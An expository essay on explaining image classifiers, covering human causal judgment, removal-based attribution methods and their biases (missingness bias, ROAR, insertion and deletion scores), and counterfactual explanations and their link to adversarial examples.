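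Process theories also have trouble with absences, since something that didn't happen can't transmit force. Yet people readily say that a ball went through a gate because another ball missed it. The missing stroke in the earlier picture of a handwritten 1 is a similar case.

For images, the gradient is the counterpart of the how-test, since both measure the effect of a small change. But a small change to almost any pixel changes the exact class score a little, so nearly every pixel would count as a how-cause. The test is useful for billiard balls because there are only two or three of them and most of the scene is irrelevant.

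### Blame without a difference

Sundararajan and colleagues write about blame, and blame does follow the but-for rule to some extent. *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) describes a man who orders dinner for a companion without knowing that she is allergic to wine. The dish contains wine and she dies. The only other dish on the menu is safe in one version of the story and contains wine in the other. Most people see the man's choice as more of a cause when the other dish is safe, although he does the same thing in both versions. Gerstenberg and Lagnado also showed 21 people two goalkeepers who had dived the wrong way. One could have saved the shot by diving the right way, while the other faced a shot too well placed to save. Fourteen people blamed the first goalkeeper more, seven blamed both equally and nobody blamed the second more.

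But people also blame those who could not have changed the result. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, gave 83 students a story about a team of four, here called A, B, C and D. The team wins if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does. When all four fail, the team would still have lost if A alone had succeeded, so by the simple rule A deserves no blame. The students gave A an average blame rating of 5.55 on a scale from 1 to 7.

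A model by Hana Chockler and Halpern allows for this by giving people partial responsibility. If N other things would have had to be different for a person's action to matter, that person's responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

When all four fail, A's success would have mattered only if C and D had also succeeded, so N is 2 and the responsibility is 1/3. If C succeeds, N falls to 1 and the responsibility rises to 1/2. If only B succeeds, A's success could have mattered only if B had failed and both C and D had succeeded, so N is 3 and the responsibility is 1/4. As predicted, the students blamed A less when B succeeded (4.46), but they didn't blame A more when C succeeded (5.43).

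In a second experiment, 61 other students rated A's blame from 0 to 10. Their ratings averaged 5.75 when everyone failed and 6.95 when C and D succeeded, in which case the team would have won if A had succeeded too. Making a difference therefore increased A's blame, but only modestly compared with the blame A received anyway. Some of that blame may express disapproval of a person who failed, though, rather than a judgment about causation.

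Suppose someone puts lethal poison in a man's beer, and before the poison works, a gunman shoots him dead. The man still dies if we remove only the poison or only the shot. Yet when David Mandel gave people a story of this kind, they rated the final event as causally more important, although the earlier one had already made the death almost certain. One could say that the shot caused *death by gunshot*, which would not have happened without it, but then the answer depends on how finely we describe the outcome. The same issue arises with an image classifier, whose output we can describe as the label "husky" or as the exact score.

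### Likely alternatives and specific contrasts

The but-for rule also doesn't explain why people call only some necessary conditions causes. When lightning sets a forest on fire, the fire needed both the lightning and the oxygen in the air, but people say that the lightning caused it, not the oxygen. According to Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's 1986 norm theory, this is because people compare an event with what is normal, and it is easier to imagine a forest without lightning than a forest without oxygen.

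Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, turned this idea into a model with two steps. People first imagine many alternative versions of the event, favouring those that are likely and close to what happened. They then judge a factor to be the cause to the extent that, across these alternatives, it goes together with the outcome. In the first step, each factor keeps its actual value with probability s, and otherwise takes a value according to its usual chances. The probability of imagining that a factor X has the value x is therefore

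s · (1 if x is what actually happened, otherwise 0) + (1 − s) · P(x)

The best fit to their experiments was s = 0.73.

They tested the model with a game of chance. A player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are coloured. The chance of a coloured ball is 5% in one urn, 50% in another and 95% in the third. In one study, all three balls were coloured. In the other, the ball from the 95% urn was black and the other two were coloured, so the player still won. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that the player won because of each coloured ball. The correlations in the table are calculated from the model's formula with s = 0.73.

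| Urn | Correlation, three coloured balls | Rating | Correlation, black ball from the 95% urn | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 | 5.52 | 0.66 | 7.65 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 6.52 | 0.47 | 6.36 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 5.12 | – | – |

The but-for rule can't produce these ratings. With three coloured balls, the player would still have won if any one of them had been missing, so each should score zero. With two coloured balls, the player needed both, so they should score equally, but people clearly favoured the unlikely one.

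A simple preference for unlikely events doesn't explain the results either, because the 50% urn ranked highest when all three balls were coloured. In the model, people often imagine alternatives where the 5% urn gives a black ball and the 95% urn a coloured one, so the result depends on the 50% urn. When the 95% urn has actually given a black ball, they mostly imagine it doing so again. The player then needs coloured balls from both other urns, and the 5% urn is less likely to give one.

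Quillien and Lucas chose s partly to fit these studies, so the close match in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The reversal between the two studies is better evidence, because they designed the second study to produce it and registered their plans in advance. Each study had about 190 participants after they excluded people who misunderstood the rules or the probabilities.

The philosopher Peter Lipton emphasised another kind of comparison, called contrastive explanation. Many requests for an explanation have the form "Why this *rather than* that?", and a good answer cites something that separates the two. The right answer therefore depends on the contrast, as in the earlier husky example. Pointed ears don't explain why a classifier chose "husky" rather than "wolf", since wolves have them too. Removing the ears might well lower the score for "husky", so a but-for test could correctly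 identify them as a cause of that score without explaining why the classifier didn't choose "wolf".

These findings count against the black baseline in particular. A black image is neither a likely alternative to a photograph nor close to it, and it is the same whatever contrast the person has in mind. IG²'s counterfactual baseline at least allows for the contrast, because it comes from a reference picture of another class. But closeness alone isn't enough. A person wouldn't naturally imagine an imperceptible change that flips the decision, even though the changed image is extremely close to the original.

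### From human judgment to explanations of networks

Even if people judge causes mainly by imagining alternatives, it doesn't follow that an explanation of a network should describe one. People might understand a decision better from a general rule or a list of the features the network used.

Tim Miller made the best-known case for bringing the two together in a 2019 review of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and other social sciences. Miller concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, and that people select one or two causes from many. A heatmap of 50,176 pixels is neither contrastive nor selective. But the review describes how people explain things to each other, which is only indirect evidence about what helps them understand a machine. Ruth Byrne, a psychologist who studies counterfactual thinking, warned in the same year that some counterfactuals help people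 understand AI systems more than others.

Explaining an outcome is a different task from saying how it could have been undone. In other experiments with stories, Mandel found that people asked how an outcome could have been undone named events that were necessary for it, while people asked for its cause focused on events that were enough to bring it about. By analogy, an altered picture shows one way to get another decision, but it may not identify what was enough to produce the decision the network made.

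The most direct test compares the two kinds of explanation on the same decisions. In 2022 Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Byrne gave 127 volunteers explanations of decisions by a simple AI system, then tested their understanding by asking them to predict its other decisions. Counterfactual explanations led to more accurate predictions than no explanation, but not than causal explanations. People were still more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations and trusted them more. The system used only a handful of named features, so it's an open question whether the result applies to images.

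Another game with urns gave a more encouraging result. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants tried to work out the hidden rule that determined the outcomes of random draws. Some saw only the draws and outcomes, while others also received explanations. Those whose explanations picked out causes the way people naturally do came closer to the rule than those who relied on observation alone or received other information about which factors were relevant. Such explanations seem to help because listeners know roughly how people choose which cause to mention, so they can reason backwards from the choice to the rule. An explanation of a network would carry this information only if the software chose causes in a similar way. The explanations in the study named causes without describing an alternative outcome, so counterfactual reasoning can be useful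 for choosing what to say even if the explanation itself is not a counterfactual.

According to Gerstenberg, simulating a counterfactual takes a mental model of how the situation works and the ability to change something in that model and follow the consequences. People have a serviceable model of colliding billiard balls but nothing comparable for a network with millions of weights, so they can't look at a highlighted ear and work out what the network would have done without it. Someone has to run the network on the altered picture and show them the result.

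### What survives of the argument

The claim that people consider alternatives when they judge causes holds up well, at least for simple physical events, but the claim that they simply imagine the cause absent does not. People also care how the outcome came about, and they compare it with an alternative that is likely, close to what happened and relevant to their question. This supports a weaker argument than the one in Sundararajan and colleagues' remark: an explanation meant to match human causal judgment should use a plausible comparison picture that suits the question. An attribution can use such a picture as its baseline, and a counterfactual explanation can show it directly, so the psychological evidence doesn't favor either method. It also doesn't establish that matching human judgment makes an explanation more useful, and the experiment by Warren, Keane and Byrne suggests that how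 much people like an explanation is a poor guide to its usefulness.

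## Removing part of an image

The most direct way to find out what a network would have done without an object is to remove the object from the image and run the network again. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of numbers, so the tester must fill the removed region with other pixel values. A removal test measures how much the class score changes after this replacement, and the result depends on the values chosen.

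### What goes in the gap

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes a photograph that a ResNet-50 classified as "freight car" with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a small grey square lowered the probability to 0.391. Greying out the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. This larger drop probably occurred because the network had never seen a freight car surrounded by flat grey patches, not because the background matters more than the car.

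Testers usually fill the removed region with black, grey (the average colour of the training pictures), random noise or a blurred copy of the original content. A more elaborate option is in-painting, in which a generative model trained to complete photographs produces content that fits the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen compared four fillings on 1,000 photographs of birds by replacing everything inside the bird's outline and labelling the result with the classifier Inception-v3.

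| Filling | What the outline contains | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | The bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | A blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | A flat silhouette | 13.3% |
| In-painting | Plausible background | 8.9% |
| Noise | A silhouette of static | 4.4% |

Blurring leaves a lot of information behind. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire pictures, a ResNet-50 still gave the right class an average probability of 0.32. They conclude that in-painting removes the bird more effectively than blurring or greying. But noise lowered accuracy more than in-painting did, although the bird's shape remains visible in the noise. The network may misclassify a picture because the bird is gone or because the altered picture confuses it, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the bird was removed.

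### Sliding a patch

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used removal in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to check whether a classifier really finds the object or just relies on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the output at each position. The attribution for a position is

A = S(x) − S(x with the square at that position)

where S can be a class score or a probability. Agarwal and Nguyen used a square of 29 by 29 pixels and moved it three pixels at a time, which takes 66 × 66 = 4,356 runs of the network per picture. The square changes 841 pixels together, so the map has no pixel-sized specks, but it has no fine detail either.

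Sliding one square over the image also fails when the evidence is overdetermined. Suppose a network can recognise a dog from either eye. Hiding one eye at a time doesn't change the output, so the map shows both eyes as irrelevant. A square big enough to hide both eyes would also hide much of the face.

### Learning what to delete

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the best region to delete, whatever its shape. Their mask m gives each pixel u a value between 1 (keep) and 0 (delete), and the search minimises

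λ · Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + P_c(x after deletion)

The sum is the total amount deleted, P_c is the probability that remains for class c, and λ is the price of deletion. Fong and Vedaldi used a mask of 28 by 28 cells and a λ of 0.0001. Deleting 100 cells therefore costs 0.01, which is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than that. They call this the deletion game. In the preservation game, the search looks for the smallest region that keeps the probability high when everything else is deleted:

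λ · Σ_u m(u) − P_c(x after deletion)

The search follows the gradient for 300 steps, so the method is closer to saliency maps than it looks. If the filling is a constant colour μ and nothing has been deleted yet, the derivative of the output with respect to m(u) is (x(u) − μ) · ∂P_c/∂x(u), the ordinary gradient times the difference between the pixel and the filling. Later steps recompute this derivative on increasingly altered images.

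Optimising the objective alone can lower the probability without removing the object, much as adversarial images do. In one photograph, the mask produced swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it added sharp shapes to the sky instead of deleting a pole. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used the coarse mask, enlarged and blurred it, penalised abrupt changes within it, and averaged the result over small random shifts of the picture. They also chose blur as the filling, because constant colours and noise make sharp artefacts easier to create. These restrictions, like FRInGe's penalties, account for part of the map's tidiness.

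For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training pictures for this class contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Across 3,558 photographs of 76 kinds of animal, the masks marked eyes as more important than feet for every kind.

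Fong and Vedaldi also fitted boxes around each method's highest scores and blurred the contents. On average, their own method gave the smallest boxes that cut the probability by a given amount, but it is optimised to do nearly that. A test with adversarial images is better evidence that the masks depend on the network's behaviour. These images look the same to a person as the originals, but their masks looked abnormal. A classifier given only the masks distinguished adversarial images from clean ones 93.6% of the time, far better than with the other methods' maps.

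### Averaging over plausible content

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, start from what the classifier would predict if it had not seen a region r. The answer is an average over everything the region could have contained, given the rest of the picture:

P(c | rest) = E[P(c | rest, x̂_r)], with x̂_r drawn from p(x_r | rest)

Nobody knows the true distribution p, so an in-painting model supplies the samples. Chang and colleagues measure the score in log-odds, s = log P − log(1 − P). The averaged score change from removing the region is then

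Δ_r = s(x) − E[s(rest, x̂_r)]

For example, let the original probability be 0.95, which is 2.94 in log-odds. If three sampled fillings give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, their log-odds are 2.20, 2.20 and −1.39, which average 1.00. Removing the part therefore lowers the log-odds by 1.94.

Their method, FIDO, gives each cell of a 56-by-56 mask a probability of being kept. It repeatedly samples masks, fills the gaps and adjusts the probabilities, which become the map. This takes about a minute per picture. (The paper's printed formulas attach the size penalties to the wrong objectives. As printed, the best preservation mask would keep the whole picture.)

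Chang and colleagues chose the preservation game because deletion produced more artefacts. A deletion mask succeeds if it raises the score of any of the other 999 classes, which is easy to do by accident, whereas a preservation mask has to support one particular class.

They compared six fillings on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The localisation error is the share of pictures in which a box around the salient pixels misses the object. The saliency metric crops the picture to that box, enlarges the crop and classifies it:

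log(box's share of the picture, at least 0.05) − log P_c(crop)

A small box with a confident prediction gets a low score, which counts as good.

| Filling | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Weaker generative model | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Stronger generative model | 57.0% | −0.021 |
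| For comparison: box in the centre of every picture | 46.9% | 0.414 |

The stronger generative model gave by far the best saliency metric and the worst localisation. Chang and colleagues consider localisation a poor test because the method is designed to find the smallest region that supports the class, while people draw boxes around whole objects. Their argument is reasonable, but every other way of filling the removed region did worse on the saliency metric than a fixed central box, so the method's success depends heavily on one model. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the generative model limits the method.

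In-painting also changes which counterfactual is tested. If the rest of the picture makes a part predictable, the in-painting model puts it back, as it did when Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of the freight car. The score then hardly moves, and the part looks unimportant even if the network relies on it. This result correctly describes what would happen if the part were hidden from the network, but not what would happen if it were absent from the scene, which is what people imagined when they judged the colliding balls.

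### Does better filling change the maps?

Agarwal and Nguyen tried in-painting in three existing methods: the sliding patch, LIME and a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion mask. The table shows results for 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The deletion score is the average class probability while the tester greys out pixels in order of attribution, so a lower score is better.

| Method and usual filling | Localisation error, usual → in-painting | Deletion score, usual → in-painting |
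|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch, grey | 41.9% → 39.0% | 0.200 → 0.177 |
| LIME, grey | 28.1% → 26.6% | 0.136 → 0.117 |
| Deletion mask, blur | 24.4% → 24.0% | 0.153 → 0.131 |

In-painting helped in every case, but the choice of attribution method mattered more. LIME with grey patches did much better than the sliding patch with in-painting. Drawing a box around the whole picture gives a localization error of 39.7%. The sliding patch did worse than that with grey patches and only slightly better with in-painting.

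In-painting helped most clearly outside the object. A grey patch entirely outside the box around the object changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an in-painted patch. Grey patches therefore make the area around the object look more important than it is. In-painting also made LIME's maps more consistent across random seeds, although ordinary LIME was more consistent on many pictures of birds and medium-sized objects.

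FIDO scored 27.9% and 0.164 in this comparison, worse than the deletion mask with in-painting on both measures. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute this to the preservation game, in which the generative model has to fill in a whole background from the object alone. The model was not trained to do this, and the backgrounds it produced contained stray feathers and beaks. Chang and colleagues had rejected the deletion game because of the artefacts it produced. Both objections seem right, and neither game completely avoids unnatural pictures.

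### Missingness bias

The main objection to removal tests is that the score may drop because the altered picture is strange rather than because the removed part mattered. Agarwal and Nguyen found that 20.5% of the greyed-out pictures LIME had made from 200 photographs were classified as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a kind of mushroom.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this effect missingness bias. They divided ImageNet pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out some of them. A ResNet-50 that had correctly classified a picture of a flatworm then classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of black squares. This happened whether they removed the most important patches, the least important ones or a random selection. With a quarter of the picture removed, the network's predictions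 were mostly unrelated to the content.

With a vision transformer, the tester can leave patches out instead of painting over them, because each patch enters the network as a separate token labelled with its position. Jain and colleagues found that the transformer's original prediction then lasted much longer as patches were removed, and when the prediction changed, it was usually to a related class.

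The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet-50 with eight different filling colours, and the maps for different colours agreed hardly more than random maps did. They then blacked out the regions that each map ranked highest. The ResNet's predictions changed about equally fast whether the maps came from the ResNet itself, a retrained copy or the transformer, or were random. When they instead dropped patches from the transformer's input, its own maps changed its predictions fastest and random maps had little effect.

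Using a transformer isn't enough if the tester still paints patches black. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. After they blacked out irrelevant areas, it answered "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network gives each answer with and without masking:

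bias = Σ_c q_c · log(q_c / p_c)

where p_c is the share of complete pictures assigned to class c, and q_c is the share of masked ones. If masking shifts the answers from half "tumour" and half "healthy" to 10% and 90%, the bias is 0.37. The measure is zero if the shares stay the same, so it misses cases in which masking swaps equal numbers of answers in both directions.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute and leaves the network unchanged. They pass its class scores z through a linear layer, Wz + b, trained so that the output for a masked image matches the network's output for the complete image. On medical images, text and tables, this often worked as well as retraining the network. But the training target is questionable, because the output *should* change when masking removes something essential, and a layer that receives only the class scores has limited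 means of detecting when this happens. The resulting map also explains the corrected model rather than the original.

### Removing and retraining

Another way to deal with strangeness is to make it familiar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR (Remove and Retrain) to compare attribution methods:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test picture.
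2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, say 50% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.

If the attribution method found the pixels that matter, the new network should have low accuracy. The flat patches can't lower its accuracy by being unfamiliar, because they were in its images throughout training.

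As a control, Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Evidently, most of the information was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

Gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad all did worse than random removal, on three data sets and at every level of removal. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging did far better than random. The sign of the scores explains a little of this difference. Squaring the basic maps, which makes strong negative scores count as important, raised them slightly above random.

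These poor results depend on what ROAR measures. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one being explained, and that removing one of two redundant features may leave accuracy unchanged. In photographs, almost every pixel is redundant because its neighbours have similar values. A method that correctly picks out scattered pixels scores no better for it if the retrained network can infer their values from the pixels in between.

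Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* how strongly this favours solid shapes. They removed pixels from photographs of 200 bird species in two ways, neither of which used a network's explanation.

| Share of picture removed | Accuracy, scattered random pixels | Accuracy, one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

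A random rectangle is an excellent explanation by ROAR's standard. Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real attribution methods without using the network or the picture. Such blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. An earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), similarly reports that its method matched the best performers on ROAR only after its maps were smoothed.

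Blurring may bring out information already present in a scattered map, as XRAI's sums over regions do, and so may improve the ranking. The random rectangles are harder to explain this way.

ROAR has another flaw, which can favour the opposite kind of map. If the removed pixels form the outline of a bird, the new network can recognise the bird from the shape of the hole. Accuracy then stays high even though the removed pixels mattered. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that, with a fixed filling colour, the mask alone carried almost as much information about the class as the altered picture. The paper proposes ROAD, which fills each gap from neighbouring pixels and adds a little noise. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that this hides the mask from the network. But ROAD still favours solid shapes. Song and colleagues found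 that blurring the maps improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Most studies use the insertion and deletion scores, which require no retraining. *RISE* (2018) introduced both as "causal metrics", meant to replace human judgments about where the object is. Each score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are added (insertion) or removed (deletion).

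Both scores come from running the original network on partly erased images, so missingness bias affects them directly. *EvalAttAI* (2023) warns of this and compares each method with random deletion. This helps only partly, because removing scattered pixels and removing an object-shaped region make an image unnatural in different ways. The bias doesn't always hide the difference between an attribution method and random maps. In Agarwal and Nguyen's test, LIME had a deletion score of 0.136, compared with 0.208 for random maps (lower is better). On photographs of places, though, the sliding patch scored 0.256, worse than random maps at 0.215.

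According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps score better on deletion, while spread-out maps score better on insertion because they reveal more of the context early. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from a real photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image unlike anything in the training data.

Ranking methods by these scores also risks circularity. Methods that hide parts of the picture get higher combined scores than methods that use gradients, and Muzellec and colleagues attribute the gap to high-frequency artefacts in the gradient. But a method such as RISE builds its map from the network's responses to partly hidden pictures, and the test measures the same kind of response. If the network reacts to the hiding itself, that reaction affects both the map and the test, which may account for some of the gap.

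### Sufficient and necessary regions

Other methods look for regions with a precise causal role instead of ranking pixels by how much they change the score. They apply the Halpern–Pearl account of causation, treating each pixel as a variable with two values, visible or masked, and the network's classification as the outcome.

A region is *sufficient* if the classifier gives the same answer when everything else is masked. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) connects such definitions to the formal theory of causes and explanations. A region is *necessary* if masking it alone changes the answer. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) adds the complete explanation, a minimal region that is both sufficient and necessary.

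For the network that recognises a dog from either eye, each eye is sufficient by itself. Neither eye is necessary alone, but the pair is, so the complete explanation is both eyes. The definitions therefore handle the case that the sliding patch missed. Under these definitions, a picture can also have several correct explanations. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) shows a photograph with three different regions, each sufficient for the same answer.

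These regions can be turned into a heatmap too. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) gives a pixel the responsibility 1/n, where n is the number of pixels in the smallest minimal sufficient region that contains it. For example, a pixel gets 1/400 if the smallest such region has 400 pixels.

Finding the regions exactly is infeasible for a typical 224 × 224 image, because its 50,176 pixels have 2^50,176 subsets. The tool ReX estimates each pixel's responsibility and uses these estimates to search for a small sufficient region, which may not be the smallest.

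The definitions are precise, but applying them also raises two practical problems. Whether a region is sufficient depends on the colour that fills the masked pixels, so the same region can be sufficient with grey and insufficient with black. Testing for sufficiency also requires masking nearly the whole image, and missingness bias is likely to be strongest under such heavy masking. A region may therefore count as sufficient partly because it stops the network from classifying the masked image as a maze.

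"Sufficient" can also be a weak requirement. The right class only has to rank first, and with 1,000 classes it could do so with a probability barely above 0.1%. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which compares the sufficient regions of different networks, reports that a network's confidence in such a region is sometimes very low. Despite these problems, the regions are a useful starting point for other methods, such as *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), which uses them to build altered medical images.

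### Removing a cue inside the network

All these tests remove something before the network sees the picture. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied what happens if the removal comes later. They ran a network on two matched pictures, one with a visual cue and one without it. At a chosen layer, they took the network's internal values at the cue's location in the first run, replaced them with those from the second, and let the network finish. Their measure is the share of the cue's effect that this undoes:

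W = (score with cue − score after the swap) / (score with cue − score without cue)

Suppose the score is 10 with the cue and 6 without it. A swap that lowers the score to 7 gives W = 0.75, and one that lowers it only to 9.8 gives W = 0.05.

Wang and Lu used pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, and of cars with misleading backgrounds or nearby objects. The swap undid most of the cue's effect in early layers but stopped working in later ones. In 86% to 93% of cases, W fell to a low value and stayed there for several layers, typically starting about 60% of the way through the network. Wang and Lu call this "evidence lock-in". By then, information about the cue had usually spread to other locations.

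Removing a visual cue from the input removes its effect, since the formula uses that result as its standard. The cue's influence persists only when it is removed partway through the computation, at its original location, so the paper's subtitle, which says that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", is easy to misread. Some of this persistence is also unavoidable if the vision transformer tested in the paper reads its answer from a separate token, because swapping the image patches after their last exchange of information with that token can't change the answer.

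The finding still matters for explanations that use a network's late layers. Grad-CAM treats each position in the last convolutional layer as a place in the image. If information has spread across positions by that layer, a highlight over the bird may partly reflect the water around it.

Wang and Lu also trained a module that replaces the cue's internal values before lock-in, and compared it with editing the cue out of the input. For each method, they measured the remaining distance from the prediction for the matched cue-free picture, as a share of the original distance. On the bird pictures, 14% remained with the module and 36% with the edited input. If the edit had reproduced the matched picture, no distance would have remained, so the 36% presumably arises because the edited and matched pictures remove the same background in different ways.

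## Changing an image until the decision changes

Removal tests measure how a change chosen in advance affects the classifier's output. For a counterfactual explanation, the user instead chooses the new decision, and a program searches for a small change to the image that produces that decision.

### The definition

The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an article on data protection law. Wachter and her colleagues wanted to give people usable explanations of automated decisions without making them study the algorithm. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have granted the loan at an income of £45,000. A counterfactual explanation gives different values for some variables that would have changed the score if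 everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, it changes as little as possible.

To find one, the program keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input x′ to solve

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output, y′ is the desired output and d measures distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the original. In practice the program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

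The counterfactual depends heavily on the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With the ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to its two valid values, the counterfactual for one student changed a grade average of 3.7 to −1.6. When they instead used the sum of absolute differences, each divided by the variable's typical spread, the counterfactual left the same student's grades unchanged and lowered the exam score from 48 to 32.4. Absolute differences tend to concentrate the change in a few variables, which makes the explanation easier to communicate.

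*Counterfactual* has a stricter meaning in causal theory. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2019) illustrates it with a slippery floor. It is summer, it has not rained, and a sprinkler has made the floor wet. To find out whether the floor would have been slippery with the sprinkler off, we keep the background causes (the season and the lack of rain), switch off the sprinkler and infer that the floor would be dry, so not slippery. A causal counterfactual starts from a chosen cause and updates everything that depends on it. Wachter and colleagues instead start from the desired outcome, treat the variables as independent and use no causal model.

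An image classifier takes only pixels as input, so running it on an altered picture is a real experiment on the network, regardless of what causes what in the world. But describing the alteration as, say, "a beard" can lead someone to conclude that the beard changed the decision, even though the picture changed in other ways too.

### Why it fails in raw pixels

Let f(x) be the score of the current class minus that of its rival, so that the decision changes when f reaches zero. A small change δ to the picture alters f by about ∇f · δ, so the decision flips when ∇f · δ = −f(x). Any part of δ perpendicular to the gradient makes the change longer without affecting the output, so the shortest change that works points along the gradient:

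δ = −f(x) · ∇f / ‖∇f‖²

To first order, the smallest counterfactual is the original image minus a rescaled saliency map, so it contains all of the map's noise. The change also tends to be invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 spread evenly over a colour photograph alters each value by about two-thirds of one brightness step.

Computer scientists call images altered to change a classifier's decision adversarial examples. The attack method DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (2020) also treats finding adversarial examples and finding counterfactual explanations as the same optimisation problem, and asks why a counterfactual should explain a decision when an adversarial example plainly doesn't.

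*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes the two by requiring an adversarial example to be misclassified and a counterfactual to be close to the original. A more distant picture shows only that its changes are enough to alter the decision, because some of them may be unnecessary. Requiring closeness works for loan applications. For images, however, the closest picture that changes the decision is the original with an invisible pattern added, so by this standard it is the ideal counterfactual.

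Choosing another distance doesn't help. In the earlier two-pixel example, the score is ½(x₁ + x₂) + 10(x₁ − x₂). Suppose both pixels are 0.5 and the decision changes when the score falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The table gives the best change on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

| What the search minimises | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the change | −2.7 | +2.4 |
| Sum of absolute changes | −4.9 | 0 |
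| Largest single change | −2.6 | +2.6 |
| Any of these, if both pixels must change equally | −51 | −51 |

The last row shows the kind of change that occurs in photographs. It is about 20 times as long as the change in the first row, so a search for the nearest picture will never choose it. The second row corresponds to a distance measure like the one that worked so well for the law students. In a photograph, minimizing that distance would put the whole change into the brightest specks of the saliency map.

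The noise arises when pixels are treated as independent units of change and the network responds strongly to changes no camera would produce. Searching without gradients would not remove it. The formula uses the gradient to describe where the network's decision changes, and a program that tried changes at random would end up near the same picture if it ran for long enough.

Wachter and colleagues warned that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as from a close one, and that counterfactuals would not be reliable for images until researchers could better describe what real images are like. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that some methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples now restrict the search to the data manifold.

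### Borrowing patches and using robust models

One way to keep a change realistic is to take it from another photograph. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) starts with photographs of two bird species, the one shown in the original image and the one the network should predict after the change. A convolutional layer represents each photograph as a grid of cells. The program tries replacing each cell of the first grid with each cell of the second, keeps the swap that most raises the network's score for the second species, and repeats until the decision changes. With 7 by 7 grids, the first step has 49 × 49 = 2,401 candidate swaps. The explanation highlights the swapped regions in both photographs, for example the two heads.

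The swapped content comes from a real photograph, so it can't be an adversarial pattern of single pixels. But the swap happens inside the network, and no actual picture corresponds to the mixture. The result also depends on which second photograph the user picks, and on the assumption that each cell describes only its own part of the picture.

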